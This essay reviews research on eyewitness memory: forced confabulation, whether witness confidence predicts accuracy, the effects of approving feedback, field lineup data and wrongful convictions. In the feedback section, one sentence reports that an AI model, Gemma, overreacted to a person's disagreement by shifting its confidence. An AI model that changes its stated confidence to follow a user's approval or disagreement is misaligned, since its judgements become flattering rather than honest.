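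Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) describe how an interviewer can insist on an answer without meaning any harm. The interviewer assumes that the witness knows a detail because they were in a position to see it, and so presses for an answer about something that was never there. The interviewer may also assume that a witness who doesn't know will say so. Scoboria and colleagues argue that witnesses are unlikely to say so regularly, even though guides to good interviewing treat "don't know" answers as essential.

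Forced-choice questions are a particular problem with children. *The Effect of a Something Else* (2022) cites several studies in which children rarely said "don't know", including some in which the interviewer had told them they could. Interview guidelines in many countries advise using forced-choice questions sparingly with children, but many forensic interviewers still rely on them. A question such as "was the car red or blue?" offers no answer for a child who didn't see the car, and a general instruction at the start of the interview may not be enough to correct for that.

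### How large is the effect?

Riesthuis and colleagues pooled 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the forced confabulation effect by Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Their estimate was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.00. An effect of that size means that a randomly chosen forced participant will have reported more invented details than a randomly chosen control about two times in three, compared with one time in two if there were no effect.

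The results behind that average varied widely from study to study. Riesthuis and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably lie, of −0.84 to 2.05. A new experiment could therefore find a very large effect, no effect or a reversal, so the average of 0.61 is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular interview.

Much of the variation goes with the choice of comparison:

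| Comparison | Number of results | Estimated *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Between different groups of people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |
| Forced answers against controls | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary ones | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |

Within-subject experiments compare details that a participant had to invent with false details that first appear on the final test. Between-group experiments compare participants who were forced to answer with participants who were not. The between-group experiments gave an estimate of 0.32, which is not statistically significant, and Riesthuis and colleagues conclude that such designs show no sign of the effect.

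That conclusion is too strong. The interval reaches up to 0.70, so a moderate effect remains quite possible. More important, 9 of the 18 between-group results compare forced with voluntary inventions, a comparison Riesthuis and colleagues call unfair because it drops the people who declined. Those nine results average −0.36 and probably lower the estimate. They come from three studies, which supplied 1,079 of the 1,387 participants. The other nine between-group results compare forced participants with controls who weren't selected for inventing something. They would be a better basis for judging the effect, but the meta-analysis gives no separate estimate for them.

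The estimated effect was 0.76 for children and 0.53 for adults, but the children's interval just includes zero because only three studies contributed. The data are too thin to tell whether there is an effect in children, although Riesthuis and colleagues write that there was none. They also could not obtain the figures from Ackil and Zaragoza's original study, in which children showed a larger effect than adults. In all, 7 of the 19 eligible studies lacked the necessary statistics.

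These gaps most affected the evidence on approval. Riesthuis and colleagues found five experiments on confirming feedback but could calculate an effect size for only one, so they have no pooled estimate for it. They could also say little about delay, because only one of their studies used a delay of more than a week. Their checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, raised no serious concerns. About 91% of the results they checked were statistically significant, close to the 89% expected from the studies' estimated power. But the interval around that expected figure runs from 27% to 99%, so the check could have missed a serious bias.

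Nearly all of this research also concerns people who watched a video as bystanders. Suspects face unanswerable questions too, and their memories may be affected differently. Riesthuis and colleagues mention a mock-crime experiment in which fabricating an account led people to forget things they had done. They also describe the case of Paul Ingram, an American whose two daughters accused him of sexual abuse. Over several months, police interrogated him repeatedly, he underwent hypnosis, and officers and his pastor encouraged him to recall the events. He came to remember committing the abuse and confessed, then recanted, and received a 20-year sentence. Riesthuis and colleagues regard his memories as false. Because the case combines demands for an answer with suggestion, approval and long repetition, we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

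### Does the question itself plant the memory?

The question "Where was he bleeding?" requires an answer and also implies that the man bled. Psychologists have known for decades that false information in a question can enter memory. In a well-known type of experiment, people see a car stop at a stop sign, then answer a question that mentions a yield sign, and many later remember a yield sign. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that the forced confabulation effect may partly be this older misinformation effect. If so, a witness who refuses to answer could still later remember blood.

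The designs that give the largest effects cannot separate the effect of making up an answer from the effect of hearing the false premise. In these designs, experimenters compare forced inventions with details that are new on the final test, which participants have neither made up nor heard before. Riesthuis and colleagues therefore looked at two studies with control groups that had heard the same questions without having to answer them. In both, the controls gave more answers to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones, so hearing a question was enough to cause some of the errors without any forcing.

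In one of these experiments, Otgaar and colleagues put the same questions about true and false events to a group that had to answer and a group that could decline, then tested both a week later. They also asked participants to rate belief and memory separately. Forcing an answer made a difference only in the youngest children, so the adult data favour the misinformation account, though a single experiment can't settle the matter against the others.

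The misinformation account explains some findings better than others. A question about bleeding can suggest blood, but it does not mention a knee, so a witness who later claims to have seen blood on the man's knee must have taken that detail from their own answer. The account also cannot explain the effect of approval. In Zaragoza's experiment, participants heard false-event questions and invented answers under both kinds of feedback, so the wording of the questions cannot have caused the rise from 26% to 38%. The same is true of the effect of approval on the free accounts that Rich and colleagues collected. The evidence that approval makes things worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that forcing alone creates false memories.

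A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would have to answer a question about a false event, the second would hear the same question but could decline to answer, and the third would not hear it. The analysis would have to include everyone, even those who declined. Afterwards the experimenters would test memory for the question's premise (whether he was bleeding) separately from memory for the detail it asked about (where). If hearing the question causes the false memory, the first two groups should be about equally likely to remember blood. If inventing an answer causes it, the first group should make more errors than the second, especially about the detail.

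The experimenters could add unanswerable questions that contain nothing false. Suppose the camera never shows the man's feet. The question "What colour were his shoes?" assumes only that he was wearing shoes, which he presumably was, but nobody who saw the clip can know the answer. If people who are forced to answer say "brown" and later remember seeing brown shoes, misinformation from the interviewer can't be the cause.

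The answer would change the advice to interviewers. If the harm comes from making something up, interviewers need only accept "I don't know" and move on. If it comes from the question's premise, even a witness who rightly declines to answer has already heard that the man was bleeding, so it would have been better to ask what happened to him.

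## Experiments on when a witness's confidence can be trusted

An interviewer can avoid questions with a false premise, such as where an uninjured man was bleeding. Police can't be sure of avoiding the same problem when they show a witness a lineup, because their suspect may not be the culprit. If he isn't, the witness should say that the culprit isn't there, since choosing anyone would be a mistake. In the laboratory, psychologists can run lineups with and without the culprit and check whether witnesses who choose the right face are more confident than those who choose a wrong one.

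US police usually conduct lineups with photographs. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes a lineup of six faces, with one suspect and five fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. In a typical experiment, participants watch a mock crime on video and then see a similar lineup. The lineup includes the culprit for about half of them, and for the rest the experimenters replace the culprit with someone who fits the same description. Participants choose a face or reject the whole lineup, then rate their confidence.

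If a real witness picks a filler, the police know at once that the witness is wrong. An innocent suspect has no such protection. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, therefore measure what a juror would want to know: of the witnesses who chose the suspect with a given confidence $c$, what share chose the culprit? If $G_c$ witnesses chose a guilty suspect with that confidence and $I_c$ chose an innocent one, the answer is

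$$\text{accuracy}_c = \frac{G_c}{G_c + I_c}.$$

Many experimenters don't designate an innocent suspect in lineups without the culprit. Wixted and Wells then estimate how often an innocent suspect would be chosen by dividing the number of wrong choices from those lineups by the number of faces in each lineup. Suppose that, with eight-person lineups, 80 highly confident witnesses choose the culprit and another 80 choose someone from a lineup without the culprit. An innocent suspect who looked no more like the culprit than the others did would receive about 10 of those 80 wrong choices, so 80 of 90 suspect identifications, or 89%, would be correct. Guessing would give 50% if half the lineups contained the culprit, because guessers would choose guilty and innocent suspects equally often.

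### Why the link once looked weak

Early researchers scored each choice as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then computed the correlation between that score and confidence. The correlation was usually between 0 and 0.2. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who chose someone, but many psychologists and courts still described the link as weak.

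Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) pointed out that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 50 witnesses are 60% confident and 30 of them are right, while another 50 are 80% confident and 40 of them are right. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, yet the correlation is only 0.22. If the two groups had instead been 20% and 100% confident, and just as well calibrated, it would have been 0.82. The correlation depends on how widely the confidence ratings are spread, which has no bearing on whether a juror should believe a witness who is 80% sure.

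Wixted and Wells make the same point with 30 invented witnesses, all of whom chose someone from a lineup and rated their confidence from 1 to 5:

| Confidence | Chose the culprit | Chose an innocent suspect | Chose a filler | Right, counting all choices | Right, counting suspects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 38% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
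| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 83% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 100% |

The correlation across the 30 witnesses is 0.36, a little below what Sporer's team found. But a juror who knew only the witnesses' confidence would still have good reason to treat a choice of the suspect made with a confidence of 5 differently from one made with a confidence of 1.

Real data show the same pattern. Wixted and Wells obtained the original records of three experiments from the 1995 meta-analysis. Across the three, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.37. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 61.4% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest.

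### Five conditions for a trustworthy statement

Wixted and Wells call a lineup "pristine" if it meets five conditions. It contains only one suspect, so a witness who guesses will probably pick a filler. The suspect doesn't stand out from the fillers. Someone warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. The officer running the lineup is "blind", meaning they don't know which person is the suspect. And the witness says how confident they are when making the choice, before hearing anything more about it.

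These rules address several of the pressures that affect forced answers. Warning witnesses that they may reject everyone reduces the pressure to answer. A blind officer can't hint at the suspect, which would add pressure to answer, or give confirming feedback by looking pleased. Taking the confidence statement right away prevents later comments from influencing it.

To see how well confidence predicts accuracy under good conditions, Wixted and Wells averaged the results of 15 experiments in which adults viewed lineups designed to be fair and rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. Witnesses who chose the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% for those with 0–20% confidence. Across experiments, accuracy at high confidence ranged only from 94.2% to 99.7%, while accuracy at low confidence ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%.

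These percentages assume that half of all lineups contain the culprit. If only a quarter did, then by Bayes' rule 97.1% would fall to about 92% and 63.7% to about 37%. If only a tenth did, even the most confident witnesses would be right only about 79% of the time. Putting people in lineups on a hunch therefore makes every witness's identification less reliable, even if the lineup is run well.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of recognition, explains why confidence should predict accuracy so well. Each face matches the witness's memory to some degree, and the culprit's face usually matches best. Witnesses express high confidence only when the match passes a high criterion. In Wixted and Wells's illustration, 37% of culprits and only 2% of innocent people pass that criterion, so about 95% of high-confidence choices are right. Another 13% of culprits and 9% of innocent people are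 chosen with low confidence, so only 59% of those choices are right. Koriat and Goldsmith's students used a similar criterion to decide which questions to skip.

The account also shows how an unfair lineup can mislead a careful witness. Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature such as a black eye. In their unfair lineups, only the suspect had that feature, whether guilty or innocent. High-confidence choices were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% when every face had the feature or the experimenters covered it up. An innocent man with a black eye can match the witness's memory strongly for a reason that has nothing to do with guilt. (Wixted and Wells have no explanation for why even the fair lineups in this experiment fell short of the usual 95% or so.)

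The evidence is stronger for some of the five conditions than for others. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, a comment on Wixted and Wells, describe an experiment in which choices of the suspect were 93% accurate with and without the warning. They argue that warnings mainly make people less willing to choose anyone. They also cite an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which an officer who knew the suspect's identity steered witnesses toward that person. Witnesses who went along with a wrong choice were less confident in it, while confidence in right choices didn't change.

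That last result suggests that pressure to answer can lead witnesses to make more wrong choices without hiding their doubt. But Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) found the opposite effect on confidence. They gave all their lineup administrators a script and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the lineup. Witnesses who chose the expected person were much more confident than witnesses who chose the same person when the administrator had no expectation.

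Timing may explain the difference. In Garrioch and Brimacombe's videotapes, the administrators' expectations changed how they behaved after the witness had chosen. None of the administrators thought they had given feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. An officer's sincere assurance that he stayed neutral is therefore weak evidence of his neutrality.

### Approval after the choice

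Wells and Bradfield (1998) tested how open approval affects witnesses. People watched an event and then chose from a lineup that didn't contain the culprit, so every choice was wrong. An experimenter told some of them "Good, you identified the suspect" and told others nothing. Everyone then answered questions about the event and their choice, including how confident they had been when they made it.

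It matters whether the question asks how confident the witness is now or how confident the witness was before the officer's comment. A witness who is told that the choice was right may reasonably become more confident in it, as the Bayesian calculation for the approving detective showed. But the comment can't change how confident the witness was before hearing it. If approval leads a witness to report higher earlier confidence, the witness is misremembering, even if the officer is well informed.

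Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, pooled this line of research, which by then covered about 7,000 participants in 20 published articles. Approval raised the confidence that mistaken witnesses remembered having by about one standard deviation, so an average witness who received approval would recall being surer than about 84% of those who didn't. Approval also led witnesses to report a better view of the culprit, by about 0.58 standard deviations, and closer attention, by about 0.48. A juror who discounts a witness's confidence and relies instead on the witness's description of the view is therefore using evidence that approval may also have distorted.

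Wells and Bradfield asked participants whether the feedback might have influenced their answers. Most said no, but it had influenced them as much as it had those who said yes. Asking a witness in court whether the officer's comment made a difference is therefore not a useful check.

Disapproval affects witnesses less than approval does. In the earlier meta-analysis *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, Douglass and Steblay (2006) found smaller effects when they compared witnesses who were told they were wrong with witnesses who were told nothing. Gemma, by contrast, overreacted more to disagreement than to agreement, although it was not recalling its earlier confidence, as the witnesses were.

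Approval raises confidence more in wrong choices than in right ones. Wixted and Wells cite Charman and Wells (2012) for this, and note that feedback therefore both raises confidence and makes it a poorer guide to accuracy. Part of the difference may arise because witnesses who choose correctly tend to start out more confident, which leaves less room for an increase. The detective whose approval took a witness from 60% to 86% would take one who was already 95% sure only to about 99%. Witnesses with a weak memory of the face may also have little besides the feedback by which to judge their choice.

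The table of 30 invented witnesses shows how much damage this could do. Suppose officers approve every choice of a suspect, and this raises the witness's confidence by one point when the suspect is guilty and two when the suspect is innocent, up to the maximum of 5. The top level would then contain nine right choices and two wrong ones, so accuracy there would fall from 100% to 82%. At level 4 it would fall from 83% to 50%. The witnesses would still have chosen the same six innocent people, but their confidence would be a poorer guide to which choices were wrong.

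*Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,565 people. Each participant saw a crime with four culprits and then four lineups. After each response, participants read either that most people had given the same answer or that most had given a different one, regardless of whether the response was right. The researchers fitted a model that estimates how often people recognized the culprit, noticed the culprit's absence, chose a suspect who stood out, or guessed. The feedback changed participants' confidence but not the four estimates, as expected, because it came after the choice.

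Bell's team also found that people who chose a suspect because that person stood out were more likely to be highly confident than people who guessed. An unfair lineup can thus increase both wrong choices and confidence, whereas feedback after a first choice can increase only confidence.

In experiments led by Wells and described by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), approving feedback distorted witnesses' accounts even when it came as much as 48 hours after the choice. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports the same effect among 134 witnesses to real crimes in the UK, so it doesn't depend on participants knowing that the crime is staged. The remedy is to write down the witness's confidence before anyone reacts to the choice, because feedback distorts the witness's later memory of how confident they were.

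### Asking again

A witness's confidence can rise without approval. In the 1990s, John Shaw and colleagues studied the effects of repeated questioning. In one study, Shaw and McClure (1996) showed students a staged event, then questioned them about it several times over the following weeks. The students became more confident in the answers they had given repeatedly, but no more accurate. Pezdek's team found a similar rise in confidence when people repeated their answers to unanswerable questions.

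Preparing for court may have the same effect. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) found that witnesses became more confident if they expected cross-examination and were encouraged to prepare for it. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsal makes a memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, so it seems truer even when it is false.

A witness who picks an innocent man from a lineup and then sees him at a hearing will recognize him more strongly, because the lineup has made his face familiar. If the witness attributes that familiarity to the crime, the second identification will be more confident but no better founded. The first choice may have been an honest guess that the witness could have withdrawn, but each further viewing makes it feel more like a memory. This is a failure of source monitoring, and even a fair second lineup wouldn't prevent it.

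### Is a confident first choice nearly always right?

Psychologists broadly agree that a witness's confidence in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy, and that low confidence at the first test is a warning that the witness may be wrong. They disagree about how much to trust high confidence at the first test, particularly when the witness had a poor view.

Wixted and Wells expected highly confident identifications to remain accurate even when witnesses remember a face poorly, because those witnesses should express high confidence less often. Several experiments fit this prediction. In one, Palmer and colleagues (2013) let people see the culprit for 5 or 90 seconds. The shorter view led to worse performance overall, but highly confident witnesses were about equally accurate in both groups.

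The most extensive recent support comes from *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), a University of Bristol doctoral thesis that re-analyses more than 58,000 identifications from published experiments. Fast, highly confident choices were consistently more than 90% accurate across varied conditions. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence and speed as signs of accuracy in four experiments with photographs of faces. Accuracy rose from 61–69% at the lowest level of confidence to 93–96% at the highest. It rose much less from the slowest to the fastest choices, and in one experiment only from 76% to 79%. Confidence is therefore the better sign for police to record if they can record only one.

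By contrast, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, found that high confidence did not predict accuracy, even after a longer view of the culprits. They showed 1,055 children and adults a theft through virtual-reality headsets, with the two culprits in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two lineups, one with a culprit and one without.

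This is a serious counterexample for children, but it provides little evidence about adults. Only 213 of the participants were adults, and so few of them made highly confident choices that the researchers couldn't plot accuracy against confidence for that group. Memory was weak at every age, even after the longer view. Wixted and Wells would predict roughly the same reluctance to express high confidence in adults who remember a face poorly. The experiment still shows that a realistic scene can leave much weaker memories than the videos in most earlier studies, and researchers have tested confidence far less often under those conditions.

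Researchers disagree partly about how accurate confident witnesses must be. Moore and colleagues count accuracy below 95% as a failure of the claim that confident witnesses are "remarkably accurate", while the Bristol thesis treats accuracy above 90% as strong support. In an earlier study by Winsor and colleagues of children who had a good view, highly confident choices were right 87% of the time at ages 4 to 6, 91% at ages 7 to 9 and 97% at ages 10 to 17. The 7-to-9 group therefore meets the thesis's standard but not Moore and colleagues'. At 95% accuracy, one in 20 of the suspects whom confident witnesses choose in court cases would be innocent, compared with one in 10 at 90%.

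Other exceptions involve adults. Moore and colleagues list experiments in which high-confidence accuracy fell below 95% because the culprit was far away, the witness decided slowly, or several viewing conditions were poor at once. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, point to people who are bad at recognizing faces. In one study, such witnesses were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

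An average can hide a group like this. Suppose one in ten fully confident witnesses recognizes faces poorly and is right 60% of the time, while the other nine are right 99% of the time. Overall accuracy is still about 95%. A juror who hears only the average will trust the tenth witness far too much, and can't identify that witness by stated confidence because all ten are fully confident.

Berkowitz and colleagues also question whether police can know that a first test is really the first. They imagine that a customer punches a shop clerk, who then sees a mugshot in a newspaper story about a different assault. The clerk becomes convinced it shows the same man and later picks him from a lineup with high confidence. Even if the lineup met all five conditions, the confidence statement would come too late. For these reasons they reject what they call the "confidence trumps all" message.

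Wixted, Mickes and two co-authors replied to Berkowitz and colleagues in *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*. In their 2017 paper, Wixted and Wells had already limited their claim about high confidence to uncontaminated first tests of a witness's memory, and acknowledged that nobody had a workable way to control suggestions made before the lineup. They also said that low initial confidence should outweigh a good view and other favourable circumstances. Berkowitz and colleagues also accept that low confidence is a warning sign.

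The criticism is a stronger argument against treating high confidence as sufficient proof than for ignoring confidence, because a confident choice can be less accurate than usual and still be more accurate than a hesitant one. Mickes and colleagues make this point about unfair lineups, where accuracy still rises with confidence but reaches a lower maximum. A detective can use the difference in accuracy between confident and hesitant choices to decide which of two leads to follow, but a juror deciding whether to convict needs to know the maximum, which may be well below 95% for a witness who had a poor view or had earlier glimpsed the suspect's photograph.

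Jurors may also misread the evidence they get. In the Bristol thesis, people watched videos of witnesses making identifications and judged whether each witness was right. They considered how confident and quick the witnesses seemed, but their judgements were no better than chance. This favours giving jurors the witness's own confidence statement from the first test, since their impressions of how sure a witness looks may not capture the useful information in that statement.

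### Faces and recalled details

All these accuracy figures are for choosing a face. Wixted and Wells excluded experiments on recalled details, so their 97% does not directly measure how often witnesses are right when they are certain of a detail, such as a man bleeding from his knee.

Police can rule out some wrong choices in a lineup because they know the fillers are innocent, but no one can remove wrong details, such as the wrong body part, from an interview transcript in the same way. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells (2006), choices made with 90–100% confidence were right 84.9% of the time when choices of fillers counted as errors, and close to 97% of the time when those choices were excluded. Even if people remembered details as well as faces and judged both memories equally well, their confident answers about details would probably be right closer to 85% of the time than 97%.

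Confidence can still help show whether a recalled answer is correct. It did for the Haifa students on ordinary general-knowledge questions, but hardly at all on deceptive ones. A misleading question about an event could make confidence less trustworthy, as a lineup does when only the suspect has a black eye.

The influences that inflate witnesses' confidence in identifying faces can also inflate their confidence in the details they recall. Approval made Zaragoza's participants more confident in details they had made up, and the repeated questions that raised confidence in Shaw's work were about events rather than faces. Imagination may also raise confidence, since Garry and colleagues (1996) found that imagining a childhood event made people more confident that it had happened. An interviewer who asks a witness to picture the scene and try again may therefore raise the witness's confidence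 without expressing approval.

These studies don't establish how often a highly confident answer is right when an interviewer has forced it. Experimenters could test this by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions about a film, requiring an answer to each, and recording the witness's confidence before the interviewer reacts. The unanswerable questions would serve the same purpose as lineups without the culprit. If forced witnesses know that they are guessing, they should rate few of their inventions at 90% confidence or more, and the answers they do rate that highly should be very accurate. Repeating the interview a week later, with approval from the interviewer for half the participants, would show how quickly high confidence becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy.

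## Evidence from police lineups and wrongful convictions

Experimenters know who committed the mock crime, so they can count how many witnesses chose the right person. In real cases, researchers don't know for certain whether the suspect is guilty. A conviction doesn't settle the question, because the jury may have relied on the identification that researchers want to check.

Researchers can still use the number of filler picks to estimate how often witnesses picked an innocent suspect, as experimenters do when they haven't designated one. In a fair six-person lineup without the culprit, witnesses should pick the suspect about once for every five times they pick a filler.

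The best data of this kind come from 348 lineups that police in Houston, Texas, ran for a study published in 2016. The witnesses had seen robberies by strangers, usually with a weapon. The officers who ran the lineups didn't know which face was the suspect's, and they recorded each witness's confidence immediately. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, list the choices at each level of confidence. The last two columns below apply the one-in-five rule to their counts:

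| Confidence | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Innocent suspects chosen, at most | Suspect choices that were right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 95% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 76% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 28% |

The other 130 witnesses chose nobody. The percentages are rough minimums because some filler choices came from lineups that contained the culprit, where no innocent suspect could be chosen.

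The researchers fitted a signal detection model of the kind that Wixted and Wells used to explain why confidence predicts accuracy. In such a model, lineups without the culprit produce mainly rejections and hesitant choices spread evenly over the six faces. The fitting procedure finds the share of lineups containing the culprit that best reproduces the counts. For Houston, that share was only 35%.

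The model's estimate of accuracy at high confidence is about 97%, assuming that half the suspects were guilty. If 35% were guilty, the estimate would be about 95% by Bayes' rule.

### Checking the model against a laboratory study

Wixted and Mickes tested the model on an experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 people saw a mock crime online and then a lineup much like Houston's. This time they could count accuracy at high confidence directly, and it was again about 97%. They then pooled the lineups as if they didn't know which ones contained the culprit, and used the model to estimate the share that did. The estimates were 45% when the true share was 50%, and 60% when it was 61%. When they mixed the data so that the true share was 35%, the estimates were 32% for one lineup format and 37% for the other.

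Critics had suggested that Houston's innocent suspects may have resembled the culprit more than the fillers did, for instance because police had picked them out from a publicized photo. The one-in-five rule would then miss many wrong choices. Wixted and Mickes fitted a version of the model that allowed for this bias and found no sign of it. Their method could detect such a bias in 200,000 simulated decisions, but the test is much weaker with only 348 real lineups, so the result is stronger evidence against a large bias than a small one.

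Researchers also disagree about whether a poor view makes confident witnesses less accurate. Giacona and colleagues (2021) concluded that it does after dividing the Houston cases by viewing conditions. Witnesses picked the suspect in 87% of highly confident choices when the view was good and 71% when it was poor. Wixted and Mickes found similar percentages in the laboratory data, 88% and 73%, but witnesses who picked the suspect were right 98% of the time with the better view and 96% with the worse one. Most of the additional mistakes with the worse view were choices of fillers.

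Both sides can be right, because Giacona's team counted choices of fillers (lineup members police know are innocent) as errors, while Wixted and Mickes left them out. When a witness recalls details, police have no similar set of answers they already know are wrong, so Giacona's percentages are a better guide to the risk of error.

In the laboratory data, witnesses who saw the culprit from farther away kept their confident choices accurate by making fewer of them. A third of the participants who saw the culprit from 10 feet chose a suspect with high confidence, compared with fewer than 3% of those who saw him from 210 feet. The 33 confident choices at 210 feet were still 89% accurate. In a harder experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020), only 19 of 1,194 people confidently chose a suspect after seeing the culprit from 20 metres, and 63% of those choices were right. Wixted and Mickes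 point out that a few careless participants could distort the result for such a small group. That is a reason to doubt the 63% figure, but it doesn't show that confident witnesses at that distance are accurate.

### Showups

In a showup, police take the witness to see one person, usually someone they have stopped near the scene soon after the crime. There are no fillers, so every mistaken identification is of an innocent suspect, and researchers can't use filler choices to estimate how often witnesses make this mistake.

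*Confidence, Latency, and Accuracy in Eyewitness Identifications Made from Showups* (Amendola, Mickes and colleagues, 2025), the National Policing Institute's final report to the US Department of Justice, used the other evidence in each case as a substitute for knowing whether the suspect was guilty. It covered 153 showups, 73 from Denver and 80 from Hartford, Connecticut. Two experienced raters scored the strength of the other evidence from 1 to 5 without seeing whether the witness had identified the suspect. The researchers separately coded the witness's words on a four-point scale from "definitely not the person" to "definitely the person". The two scores correlated at 0.56.

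*Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the other evidence was strong for each witness response, leaving out 11 cases where it was middling. It was strong in 72 of the 79 cases where the witness said "definitely", 35 of the 36 with "probably", and 4 of the 10 with "possibly". It was also strong in 4 of the 17 cases where the witness said this was not the person.

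These results support treating a hesitant identification as a warning, although only ten witnesses were hesitant. They provide little information about the value of certainty, since "definitely" did no better than "probably". The correlation also includes the rejections, so it partly reflects whether witnesses identified the suspect at all. The evidence against the suspect may also depend on the identification, because a witness who says "definitely" gives police more reason to arrest and search the suspect, and they may then find more evidence.

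Amendola's team had to discard many other cases because the files contained no usable statement of confidence. When asked how confident they were, some witnesses gave answers such as "that was the hat he was wearing". Many US police agencies ask witnesses only to say yes or no to whether this is the culprit. Amendola and colleagues warn that this format may push unsure witnesses to say yes, or to say no for fear of a mistake. The format puts mild pressure on witnesses to answer and leaves no record of their doubt.

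The project included an experiment with 229 visitors to a science festival, who saw an actor for ten seconds and, about five minutes later, saw either the same actor or a different one. All 72 people who said it was definitely the same person were right. Real showups can be far more suggestive. In a field experiment by Eisen and colleagues (2022), the suspect stood beside a police officer and held his hands as if handcuffed. Half of the false identifications were highly confident, compared with 27% in live showups in the laboratory. The officer and the apparent handcuffs pressed the witness toward one answer, and here the pressure seems to have increased confidence as well as errors.

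### From "not sure" to certain

Exonerations are among the few real cases in which researchers can be confident that the witness was wrong. The National Academies guide describes the conviction of Uriah Courtney for a sexual assault on a 16-year-old. When the victim first saw the police photographs, the victim called Courtney's "most similar" but was "not sure" and reported being 60% confident. At trial the victim was certain, and so was a passing driver who had seen the attacker. Courtney received a life sentence and served eight years before DNA tests excluded him and pointed to a man who lived near the scene.

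The lineup was poor. The witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee stood out most. The officer also knew which photograph was the suspect's. These flaws may explain why both witnesses chose Courtney, but nobody can tell from the case why 60% confidence became certainty. The victim's doubt was on record, and it would have been a better guide for the jury than the certainty in court.

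Brandon Garrett, a law professor, looked for similar signs of early doubt in the first 250 US convictions that DNA evidence overturned. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 190 of them, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues report that witnesses in 34 of these cases testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64 cases they had initially chosen a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they had said that they never saw the culprit's face. In total, 91 cases had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one.

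Wixted told a jury in 2019 that a record of the first test existed in 91 of these 161 cases, and that the witness was not confident in any of them. But the 91 are the cases in which Garrett found a warning sign, so they all contain one by definition. In the other 70, the witness may have been confident at first, or the lawyers may never have asked about it. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

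Most of what Garrett knew about early confidence therefore came from witnesses' trial testimony. Since approval makes witnesses remember having been surer than they were, some may have forgotten that they had hesitated. The figure of 34 is probably too low, but no one can say by how much.

According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Wixted's larger 2025 analysis covered more than 900 exonerations involving mistaken identifications in court and found reports of the first identification for 208. In 190 of these, the witness had rejected the lineup, chosen a filler or hesitated. In the other 18, or about 9%, the witness had confidently chosen the innocent suspect. Wixted and colleagues had written in 2018 that Garrett's cases contained no such confident first errors.

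### Why exonerations give no error rate

The 9% is the share of known errors that were confident, so it doesn't show how often confident witnesses are wrong. To find that, researchers would also need to count the confident witnesses who were right, and exoneration records leave them out. The records would be the same whether the 18 confident errors came from 200 confident identifications, in which case 91% were right, or from 2,000, in which case 99.1% were right.

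The known errors are also an unusual sample. DNA is most useful in sexual assaults by strangers, and defence lawyers can more easily reopen a case if the witness hesitated at first. Wixted counts five exonerations that came about partly because the first identification was weak or negative. Errors by confident witnesses may therefore be harder to discover. On the other hand, prosecutors may drop cases with hesitant witnesses before trial, which would make confident errors more common among convictions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

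Some witnesses had also been influenced before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses and found that in 321 of them, an eyewitness had led police to suspect the innocent person. For example, a victim might have seen a man in the street and told police that he was the attacker. A lineup held after such an identification has the same weakness as one held after the witness has seen the suspect's mugshot in a newspaper.

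### The dispute over Paul Ingram

All these cases concern mistakes about who committed a crime, but Paul Ingram came to remember crimes that may never have happened. In 1988, when Ingram, a sheriff's deputy in Washington State, was first accused of abusing his daughters, he said he could not remember any abuse. He confessed after months of interrogation and pleaded guilty. He later tried to withdraw the plea, but the courts refused.

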